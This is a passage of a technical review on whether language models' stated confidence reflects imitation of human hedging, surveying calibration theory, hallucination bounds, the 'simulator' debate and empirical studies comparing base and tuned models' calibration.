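Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right, and conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model. This is a position paper, and all three are affiliated with a company and propose a different class of model. The example supports their conclusion about calibration, but it also shows that confidence phrases learned from text can carry information.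 *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns only that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication.

The table assumes that within each group of questions, hard and easy, whether the model adds the phrase is independent of whether its answer is right. This can fail because the context for the phrase includes the answer the model has just written, and that answer is evidence about the author.

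The bishop example changes if only 80 of every 100 posters looked the year up. Those 80 all write 1812, and 95% of them add "I'm certain". The other 20 guess evenly among the ten candidates, and 20% of them add the phrase. A model that has learned these patterns gives "I'm certain" a probability of 0.93 after 1812, where nearly every poster had looked the year up, and 0.20 after 1815, where every poster was guessing. Its stated confidence now depends on whether the answer is right. But the model can do this only if it has learned that 1812 is the year most people give. If it can't distinguish between the ten years, it gives the phrase a probability of 0.80 after each of them. The answer therefore helps the model choose the right phrase only to the extent that the model has already learned which answer is likely to be right.

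How much writers' hedging helps a model also depends on whether the same questions are hard for both. Anyone with a reference book can easily find a bishop's birth year. Almost any writer can easily count the letters in a word, but language models have sometimes miscounted them.

### Where the truth settles the next word

The problem largely disappears in text where the facts determine what comes next. For example, a quiz might print "The bishop was born in 1812. True or false?" and then give the answer. Bold and timid authors who know the answer must both write "True" if the year is right and "False" if it is wrong, so the second factor in the mixture is 0 or 1 and is the same for all of them. The model's uncertainty about the bishop therefore shows in the probability of the next word, which log loss pushes towards calibration.

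P(True) and the answer probability on a multiple-choice question both use this kind of context. Stated confidence doesn't, because no fact about the bishop determines whether the next word is "certain" or "fairly".

Measured P(True) still depends on the prompt and on where the proposed answers come from, as well as on the model. If half the statements in such quizzes are true, and their setters choose false years from the same ten candidates, the model's best prediction for "True" is 0.5. That is calibrated for quizzes but far too high for years the model has drawn at random, since only a tenth of those are right. Including labelled examples of the model's own guesses in the prompt could lower the figure. A prompt that made it look as if a poster had looked up the proposed year would push the figure towards 1, as in the game with the boxes.

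Judging an answer may be easier than producing one. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a judge of validity by checking whether it gives a statement more than a threshold probability. They test this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice the judge's, minus small terms for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers. A model that often produces errors could therefore still be a good judge. But P(True) doesn't help when authors share a misconception, because they will confidently write "True" after a false statement and the model will learn to predict that.

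### Asking for a careful forecaster

A prompt can also describe a better-calibrated author. For example, it might introduce the answers as the work of a careful forecaster whose percentages have proved accurate, and include a few examples with well-chosen numbers. This raises the weight of such writers in the first factor, which could remove much of the overconfidence. It could also lead the model to use the whole range of percentages instead of a few stock phrases.

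But the forecaster's numbers are calibrated to what the forecaster knows. Suppose forecasters in the training text usually check a reference book, write "90%" beside a birth year, and are right 90% of the time. A model that imitates them will also write "90%" beside the bishop's birth year, but because it has no reference book to check, it will be right only 10% of the time.

A better prompt would say that the forecaster is answering from memory. The typical number would then fall, perhaps to 20%, which is much closer. But the model would still be simulating a human expert's memory, which has different gaps from its own. To get the numbers right question by question, the prompt would have to evoke an author who knows exactly what the model knows. No person does, and the earlier models whose output appears in the training text have different knowledge too. The model may have a usable estimate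 of its own uncertainty, as the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues suggests for base models on questions with short answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether a prompt can get the model to write that estimate down.

### Is the model simulating anyone?

Many people who study language models describe them as simulators. On this view, the trained network is more like a set of physical laws than a person. Given the opening of a text, it simulates the characters the opening implies, whose beliefs and aims are distinct from anything in the network as a whole. A better network would portray an ill-informed character more accurately, but the character would be no better informed. Greater skill at prediction would therefore not by itself make stated confidence better calibrated.

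*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this view to chatbots. It compares the model to an author and the assistant to a character that post-training selects and refines. This helps explain some strange chatbot statements that would be true of a human writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook. A model that says "I'm certain" without having looked anything up could be making the same kind of statement.

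Marks and colleagues also consider a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. The bishop's birth year is closer to the second case. The model writes a character who has looked up the year, but it can't supply the year the character would have found. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains assistants' behaviour.

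Critics of the simulator view have used hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, as evidence against it. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) describes asking ChatGPT to review nonexistent films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. An honest character should admit to never having heard of the film, but ChatGPT wrote the reviews. The essay attributes this to the training text, which contains many opinions but few admissions of ignorance because people who haven't seen a film seldom post about it.

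One commenter replied that the model still simulates people, but a skewed sample of them, in situations where they have an answer. For stated confidence, the two descriptions lead to the same prediction. Suppose 1,000 people read a question and 20 know the answer, but only 12 reply, 10 with an answer and 2 to say they don't know. Then 83% of the replies contain an answer, although only 2% of the readers knew it. Training with log loss fits the model to the replies. The mixture formula allows for this as long as *a* stands for the people who wrote something, in the situations in which they wrote it.

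*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023) objects that a model doesn't simulate a single author. Its example is a news report that begins with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model gave a probability of about 90% that the text came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but it could hardly have identified which of the newspaper's writers was responsible. The prediction averages over everyone who might have written the passage, as the mixture formula describes. The formula doesn't require the network to keep a list of authors with a probability for each.

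The essay's other objection is that good prediction doesn't guarantee good generation. If a model gives a probability of 1% at every step to a token that never occurs in real text, its loss rises by only about 0.01 nats per token, but a 1,000-token passage it generates will almost certainly contain that token. What the model writes after the token has no effect on its loss, because the token never appears in the training text.

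This weakens one part of the birth-year argument. If all posters look the year up, a wrong year followed by a statement of confidence never occurs in the training text. A model that could detect its error after writing a wrong year could then output "I'm not sure" without increasing its log loss. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalises stated certainty about errors the model can detect, and the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises to contexts absent from the training text. In the original example, the model cannot detect the error, so the loss still favours "I'm certain" as strongly as before.

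In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes recommends asking what the training data contain instead of what an accurate simulation would do. For example, a model given only the title of a blog post and asked what the post says about the history of its field may invent the contents. Barnes suggests that this happens partly because many training documents have lost text or images that later passages still discuss. She also expects some detectable difference inside the network between copying a quotation from the prompt and making one up, because the two involve different computations. She therefore rejects the idea that a model couldn't learn to tell reading from invention because it is simulating a reader either way. There could likewise be a detectable difference between knowing an answer and guessing, even when the simulated author sounds equally certain in both cases.

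Post-trained models may not imitate an author to the same degree. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested this by training the open-weight chat model on about 20,000 invented documents, which said that Qwen3 holds some false belief and that the belief is false. A model that only predicts what Qwen3 would say should repeat the error when told that it is Qwen3 and give the truth when told that it is Claude. The model did this to a moderate extent with harmless errors about biochemistry, much less when the error could hurt someone, and not at all when the documents were only put in the prompt rather than used for training. The experimenters consider this largely a negative result for the idea that the model is predicting a character, although they note that it may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part.

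In a side result of the same experiments, as the model trained on documents about new facts, its answers about other new facts it had not yet seen became more confident but no more accurate. This is weak evidence because another language model graded the answers, but it is what one would expect if the model had picked up the documents' assured tone before their content.

### Why calibrated models must sometimes assert falsehoods

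The model in the birth-year example asserts a year it doesn't know. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, any model calibrated to its training text will assert things it doesn't know at a predictable rate. The theorem concerns "factoids", arbitrary pieces of information that nobody can work out from one another, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when.

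Calibration here refers to how often people write something. Take all the factoids that the model generates with roughly the same probability. The model is calibrated if, on average, people write them with that probability too.

The proof starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the facts in a large sample of documents appear exactly once, then about 20% of new documents will state a fact that is missing from the sample. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would give these missing facts no probability, so its miscalibration would be 0.2. A calibrated model therefore has to generate claims that aren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so almost all the new claims it generates are false.

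With n training documents, the theorem states that for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Suppose there are a million documents, half of the lunch facts appear once, each fact has a million possible falsehoods, and miscalibration is 0.05. The bound is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 44% of the lunch claims the model generates are false.

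Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one factoid, that the training text contains no errors, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. Their most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. A person who eats the same lunch every day violates this assumption, because the model could learn the habit and make fewer mistakes. Weaker versions of the theorem allow some irregularity. Real training data does contain errors, which should lead the model to make more mistakes.

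In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added questions and an "I don't know" option to the original theorem. In their version, the text that follows a question is the correct answer with some fixed probability, α, and otherwise "I don't know". This probability can differ between questions, but it describes the people who write the answers and does not depend on what a model has learned.

The birth-year example also works with an admission of ignorance in place of the confidence phrase. Suppose α, the probability of naming a date rather than saying "I don't know", is 0.9 for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. A model that has learned α but not the date names a date 90% of the time, and about one in 365 of those dates is right, so it still makes errors even though it can decline. If α is also 0.9 for a celebrity whose birthday the model knows perfectly, the model says "I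 don't know" just as often about the celebrity.

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid falsehoods by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would not be calibrated. The theorem also does not cover every kind of error. Arithmetic, for example, follows rules that a model can learn. The titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

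Kalai and Vempala's theorem is also consistent with a model that can recognise its own falsehoods. They expect even an ideally intelligent model to generate falsehoods if its goal is to predict text accurately.

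## Evidence that models copy how people express confidence

If a model's stated confidence imitates human writing, it should show human habits, such as a preference for round numbers. It should shift when the prompt suggests a different writer, even if the answers stay the same. It should also depend only loosely on whether a particular answer is right, though the same would be true of a model that estimates its own accuracy poorly. The experiments provide fairly good evidence that models imitate human phrasing, but much weaker evidence that their stated confidence is only imitation.

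### Round numbers and national habits

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2) questions on subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. They had each model give an answer and a confidence percentage in the same reply. Most of the stated percentages were between 80% and 100%, usually at multiples of 5. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4.

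Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. They cite counts from *Navigating the Grey Area* rather than examining training data themselves. In a sample of the Pile, a large public training corpus, percentages peak at multiples of 5 and 10, with especially large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. The counts include phrases like "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval", so they show which numbers are common in text rather than how people express confidence. Those frequencies alone could still lead a text predictor to favour "95" over "93".

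A poor internal estimate of whether each answer is right would explain why the stated numbers cluster, but not why they are so high or fall on multiples of 5. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has no basis for varying its stated confidence. The best single number for it to state is its average accuracy, but LLaMA 2's stated confidence was off from that by about 72 points on the school word problems of GSM8K.

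Web text may not explain why models' stated confidence is so high either. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 wrote more hedges than expressions of certainty, while versions trained on human preferences did the reverse.

A comparison across languages separates the two explanations better. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages. Linguists had already documented that Japanese speakers tend to hedge by default, while German and Mandarin speakers express certainty more often. GPT-4o followed these norms. Hedges made up 59% of its confidence phrases in Japanese, while expressions of strong certainty made up 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, compared with 42% in English.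 Yet its accuracy was almost the same in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%).

A poor estimate of correctness would not explain why a model sounds doubtful in Japanese and certain in Mandarin about the same questions. This difference between languages is the best evidence for imitation among these studies, though the prompts may have contributed to it. Each prompt contained ten example answers, five certain and five uncertain, with phrases that crowdworkers had supplied in the language being tested. Other crowdworkers judged how strong GPT-4o's phrases were, and they agreed with one another only moderately, and least in Mandarin.

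### Changing the wording of the prompt

*Navigating the Grey Area* tests how a confidence phrase placed before the answer affects whether the answer is correct. The model is given a prompt such as "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's" and continues from there. The paper uses 50 phrases, with 200 questions from each of three trivia sets and 53 questions about capital cities.

GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly after expressions of doubt but only 40% after expressions of certainty. If confident writers are usually right in the training text, a model that imitates them should instead be more accurate after "I'm certain". On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with no added phrase. Accuracy fell most after verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows. GPT-3 got only 14% of the capitals right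 after "We realize it's", but all of them right after many other phrases. The gap between doubt and certainty was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82% on TriviaQA after hedges and 79% after emphatic phrases.

A phrase's predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that rare phrases confuse the model. The researchers instead proposed that expressions of certainty appear more often in questions in the training text, that expressions of doubt appear more often in answers, and that "I'm certain" therefore makes the model continue like someone who needs help. They counted phrases in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile.

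The counts for doubt support the explanation. "I think", "it could be" and three similar phrases appear 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions, and the difference remains without "I think". The counts for certainty give much weaker support. Seven phrases together appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, but "I know" accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the rates are 34 and 35. The paper says "I'm sure" and "It must be" are less than half as common in answers as in questions, and this account repeated that earlier, but it is wrong for both phrases. "I'm sure" is only slightly rarer in answers, and "It must be" is nearly twice as common there. The explanation may therefore work for verbs like "know", but it doesn't explain the drop after "I'm certain".

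Percentages in the prompt had a similar effect. GPT-3 answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt gave a figure between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. People often use "100%" to deny certainty. Of 100 uses the experimenters sampled from question and answer posts, 44 included a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

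In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts than as laymen, though their accuracy was similar. Demographic descriptions also shifted stated confidence in line with stereotypes, such as lower confidence for women. We would expect these shifts if the models imitate how people express confidence, but not if they merely have poor internal estimates of their accuracy. However, a model told to be a layman may state lower confidence because it is following the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that stated confidence can depend on a persona in the prompt, but not that it does so when the prompt doesn't mention one.

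They also made a comparison without personas. GPT-4o either answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right, or only estimated how many it could answer. On expert-level questions, leaving out the answers reduced ECE from 0.32 to 0.21 in physics, from 0.31 to 0.16 in chemistry and from 0.21 to 0.10 in biology. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers dominates the task, so the model defaults to a standard level of confidence. The results also fit an explanation based on the self-delusion in the game with the two boxes, in which the model treats an answer already in the context as the work of someone who knew it.

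Verbalized confidence also depends on the form of the request. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.18 on science exam questions when it stated probabilities and 0.07 when it chose among 12 phrases, with nearly the same accuracy. GPT-4o also supplied the numerical values assigned to the phrases, so the lower error could come from those values rather than from better judgement. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requests for "probability", "confidence" and "certainty" on different scales and found that larger models gave more stable numbers.

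### How much the number depends on the answer

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, stated confidence poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, where chance is 0.5, and 0.63 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it gave "100%" as its confidence for every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064 because 93.6% of the answers were right, but the identical confidence scores couldn't be used to identify the errors.

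To look for a better signal, they sampled five answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and measured how much the answers agreed. On GSM8K, agreement had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence, so the model's answers contained information about its errors that its stated confidence lacked. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, agreement was barely better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.60. A poor internal estimate explains that result just as well as imitation does.

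Even the GSM8K result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could have reported how often its sampled answers agreed, since it may have been unable to predict what four other attempts would produce.

Stated confidence is sometimes more informative. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models' answers were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they hedged. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), the numbers a Gemini model stated on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.75. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) identified activity inside a Gemma model that helps predict the stated number even after accounting for token probabilities.

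Sampling a single number can also hide information. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that the numbers Qwen3-32B states still fall on a few values. The experimenters replaced the sampled number with an average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. In the Canberra example, the model gave a probability of 0.5 to "95", 0.3 to "90" and 0.1 to "80", so the weighted average of these three is about 92. If "95" were still the most likely number on another question but "80" had a higher probability, the average would be lower.

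To get at least 98% accuracy on the answers they kept, a user would have to reject 39.7% of cases with the sampled numbers but only 28.1% with the averages. One would expect this both from a model that imitates writers who hedge somewhat more on hard questions and from a model that rounds a real internal estimate, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a phrase keeps the same meaning for a given model. They let seven models choose their own phrases on seven datasets. If 80% of a model's "fairly certain" answers were right on the training part of a dataset, they took the phrase to mean 80% for that model. The average calibration error of these values was 8 points on the test part of the same dataset and 18 points on the other datasets. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also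 changed between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The small error within a dataset is weaker evidence of a stable meaning than it seems. Suppose a model chose its phrases at random and answered 90% of one dataset correctly. Every phrase would be about 90% accurate on both parts of it, and the error would be close to zero. On a dataset where the model was right half the time, every phrase would be about 50% accurate, and the phrases' order by accuracy would be random.

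The measurements resemble a milder version of this. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. That could happen because the model estimates its own accuracy poorly, or because it imitates writers who use the same phrase differently in law and in mathematics. More accurate models used phrases more consistently, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

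### Tracing confidence back to the training text

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data of language models for the source of their stated confidence. Their method, TracVC, requires models with public training data, so they mainly used the OLMo family. They asked each model a question and then asked for the probability that its answer was correct.

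For each question, they retrieved two sets of ten documents from the pre-training data and two more sets from the post-training data. In each pair, the content set shared words with the question and answer, and the confidence set shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. For a question about an escape from Alcatraz, the content set might include articles about the prison, while the confidence set might include unrelated texts that contain the word "confidence".

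They then estimated each document's influence from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. When two texts' gradients point the same way, a training step that makes one text more probable tends to do the same for the other. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for the training document and for the full exchange, including the stated number. A score of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. To save computation, Xia and colleagues used only the gradient for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

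Finally, they compared every content document with every confidence document in the matching set, making 100 comparisons per pair of sets. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons in which the content document scored higher, divided by the number in which the confidence document did.

| Model | Ratio | Share won by content documents | Ratio with the stated number left out |
|---|---|---|---|
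| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues take the ratio of 0.78 as a sign that OLMo2-13B may mimic the language of certainty. The results for the two smaller models suggest the opposite, and none of the shares is very far from half. When they averaged influence scores over each set of ten documents, the content documents scored higher, which also conflicts with the result for OLMo2-13B.

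A more basic problem is that the ratio hardly changes when the stated number is left out, as the last column shows. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of where that number came from, although Xia and colleagues present the small differences as evidence that the method is robust. The question, answer and request make up most of the text whose gradient they measure.

They warn that influence estimates for single documents are noisy and sometimes fail to predict the effect of retraining, so they rely on totals. They also warn that word matching can miss relevant documents that use different words, and that a document can contain both kinds of information. They also note that all the models had received post-training, though its later stages rarely changed whether a ratio was above or below 1.

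Even a more reliable ratio wouldn't show whether models imitate how people express confidence. A model could learn from documents about Alcatraz how confident people sound when they write about it, and it would then be imitating them despite a ratio above 1. It could also learn from documents about confidence how to put a real internal estimate into words, in which case the ratio would be below 1 even though the model wasn't merely imitating.

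### How well calibrated are human writers?

The people whose writing models learn from are not perfectly calibrated. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on matching CT scans, which show more detail. The researchers used a survey of radiologists to assign numerical meanings to phrases, and a language model to extract the diagnoses. Conditions that radiologists described with phrases like "possibly" were present more often than those phrases implied, while conditions they called "likely" were present less often than that word implied.

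Calibration also varied with the condition and the radiologist. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. One often wrote "may", while another preferred "likely". So the accuracy of claims made with a given phrase depends on the subject in human writing too, much as it varied across datasets for the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

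Outside medicine, a hedge may not even indicate doubt. *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) studied online discussions in which people made decisions together. "Probably", "maybe" and "might" were among the words that identified the more confident participants, while "guess" and "could" identified the less confident ones. On Stack Exchange, many hedges are there for politeness. *Navigating the Grey Area* examined a sample of 100 uses of "I think" in answers and found 25 that politely gave instructions or corrections.

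Even perfectly calibrated radiology reports would not make a model's "likely" reliable, because the radiologists wrote them after seeing X-rays that a model continuing the text does not have.

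## Measurements on base models and their tuned versions

Most of the experiments on imitation used chatbots, and post-training may have changed how those models state their confidence. Base models are a better test because they have had no post-training. If training on log loss leaves a gap between a model's probabilities and its written percentages, base models should show that gap too.

### What the 2022 study measured

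Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved questions. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out its chosen option instead of giving a letter.

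A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them. To test whether the models could judge an option by itself, the researchers took MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

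P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true, and the models did better on this measure. When the proposed answer was either the correct option or a random wrong one, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The models were worse at judging their own answers, which the researchers sampled on trivia questions, arithmetic, programming problems and other tasks. Without examples from the same task, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples it was reasonably well calibrated, although its ranking of right answers above wrong ones improved less.

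This fits the earlier account of P(True), in which labelled examples of a model's own guesses correct a probability fitted to quizzes. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. Those samples give the model some of the information that an experimenter gets by measuring how often sampled answers agree.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models gave this prediction through an extra numerical output rather than in written text. After training on trivia, the predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often much too low on other tasks. To test whether the predictions reflected a model's own knowledge, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text. On questions that only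 one model answered correctly, the average prediction was about 0.47 for that model and 0.41 for the other. The predictions were therefore partly specific to the model, but they could have depended mostly on how hard the questions were for models in general.

The study has no results on the percentages that base models write when asked how confident they are. The researchers briefly trained models to write a confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, hoping that examples in the prompt would then help on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, and they used the numerical output instead. They also point out that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what people say.

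### Three readings of the same models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured answer probability, P(True) and stated percentages on the same MMLU questions. They used six open-weight models, each in a base and a tuned (post-trained) version. The table gives the expected calibration error, with the tuned models in their usual chat format.

| Model | Base: answer probability | Base: P(True) | Base: stated | Tuned: answer probability | Tuned: P(True) | Tuned: stated |
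|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

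The base version of Llama 3.1 70B answers 74% of the questions correctly. The probabilities it gives to the four letters are off by 6 points on average, and its P(True) by 3, but its stated percentages are off by 17. The tuned version answers 79% correctly, but its errors are larger, at 11 points for the letter probabilities, 11 for P(True) and 41 for the stated percentages. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated when models chose from a list of phrases instead of giving a percentage, with an average error of 0.34 for the base models and 0.50 for the tuned ones.

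The comparison between answer probability and stated percentage is unfair, though. The probabilities of the four letters add up to about 1, so they average about 0.25. One option in four is correct, so this average is about right even if the model knows nothing. For the other two readings, the researchers asked about the four options one at a time, so three of every four questions concerned a wrong answer. Nothing makes these four values add up to 100%, and in the tuned models they added up to between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports a similar excess for Qwen3-8B. The model's P(True) values for competing answers to a question often added up to more than 1, even on questions it had answered correctly.

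P(True) and the stated percentage make a better comparison, because both concern the same options, one at a time. The stated percentage still has the larger error in all six base models, where its average error is 0.39 compared with 0.10 for P(True), and in all six tuned models. Post-training cannot explain the gap in the base models, because they had none.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because P(True) is a probability, while the stated percentage is a single number that the researchers picked from the model's distribution over numbers. If they had recorded only whether "True" or "False" was more likely, P(True) would have become 0 or 1 and lost much of its calibration. A weighted average of the possible percentages, like the one computed for Qwen3-32B, might have been more accurate than the single number.

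They chose the number by scoring every whole percentage from 0 to 100 rather than letting the models write freely. From each score they subtracted the score the same percentage gets in a neutral context without the question, and they took the highest result. This correction counts against a number like "95" if it is likely after almost any request for a percentage, so the errors are not simply due to a few common numbers. But the argument about log loss concerns what a model does write, and this method may choose a percentage that the model would rarely write.

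### Do the numbers distinguish right options from wrong ones?

With four options, a model that always outputs 25% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B has a P(True) error of only 0.02, but its Brier score is 0.188, so its P(True) is hardly more useful than a constant 25%. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B has a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) is both calibrated and informative.

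The same check works for stated percentages. A model that writes the same confidence c beside every option, with c above 0.25, has an ECE of c − 0.25 and a Brier score of

(c − 0.25)² + 0.1875.

The tuned version of Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.65, the same scores it would get by assigning 93% to every option, right or wrong. The scores of the tuned Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B also match those from constant percentages, about 96% and 76%. This suggests that the models' percentages were little help in identifying the correct option, though it doesn't prove that each model gave the same number every time.

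Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. Its tuned version has an ECE of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.36 that giving the same percentage every time would produce at that ECE. The base version's Brier score is 0.14, compared with 0.22 for a constant percentage with the same ECE. Both versions' percentages therefore carry information about which option is right, although their overall level is wrong. This fits both imitation and a badly reported internal estimate.

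### Asking only about the chosen answer

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice sets: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. They asked only about that answer, as people do in ordinary use.

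The gap appears in all nine combinations of base model and question set. The error of the answer probabilities ranges from 0.005 to 0.084, and that of the stated numbers from 0.108 to 0.591. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the stated number can depend very little on accuracy.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, answer probability | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
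| ARC-Easy | Base | 82% | 49% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| ARC-Easy | Tuned | 82% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | Base | 64% | 48% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | Tuned | 68% | 92% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 71% | 47% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | Tuned | 76% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The base model's accuracy varies by 18 points across the three sets, but its average stated confidence varies by only 2. The tuned model's average stated confidence is also nearly constant, at about 40 points higher than the base model's.

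These base models are underconfident in eight of the nine combinations, meaning that their average stated confidence is below their accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence is 27%, but its accuracy is 85%. This underconfidence is consistent with the argument about log loss, which allows errors in either direction, and with Zhou and colleagues' finding that base models produce hedges more often than expressions of certainty. Wrong answers with a stated confidence such as 95% are more typical of tuned models.

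Tuning made stated confidence worse in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but it reduced the error in six of the nine cases that Proskurina and colleagues tested. Differences in which answers the models were asked about can explain much of this disagreement. Suppose tuning raises the confidence a model usually states from 50% to 90%, whichever answer it is asked about. If the experimenter asks only about the answer the model chose, and 82% of those answers are right, the error falls from 32 points to 8. If the experimenter asks about all four options, only 25% of which are right, the error rises from 25 points to 65.

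In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the models gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. The average error of the ratings was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for tuned ones.

They also measured something close to faithfulness by comparing each rating with the probability the model gave to its answer. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. It was slightly lower for base models (0.118) than for tuned ones (0.172), but the difference could be due to chance. Among base models, the correlation tended to rise with size. Small ones often gave 8 or 10 whatever the question, while larger ones used more of the scale.

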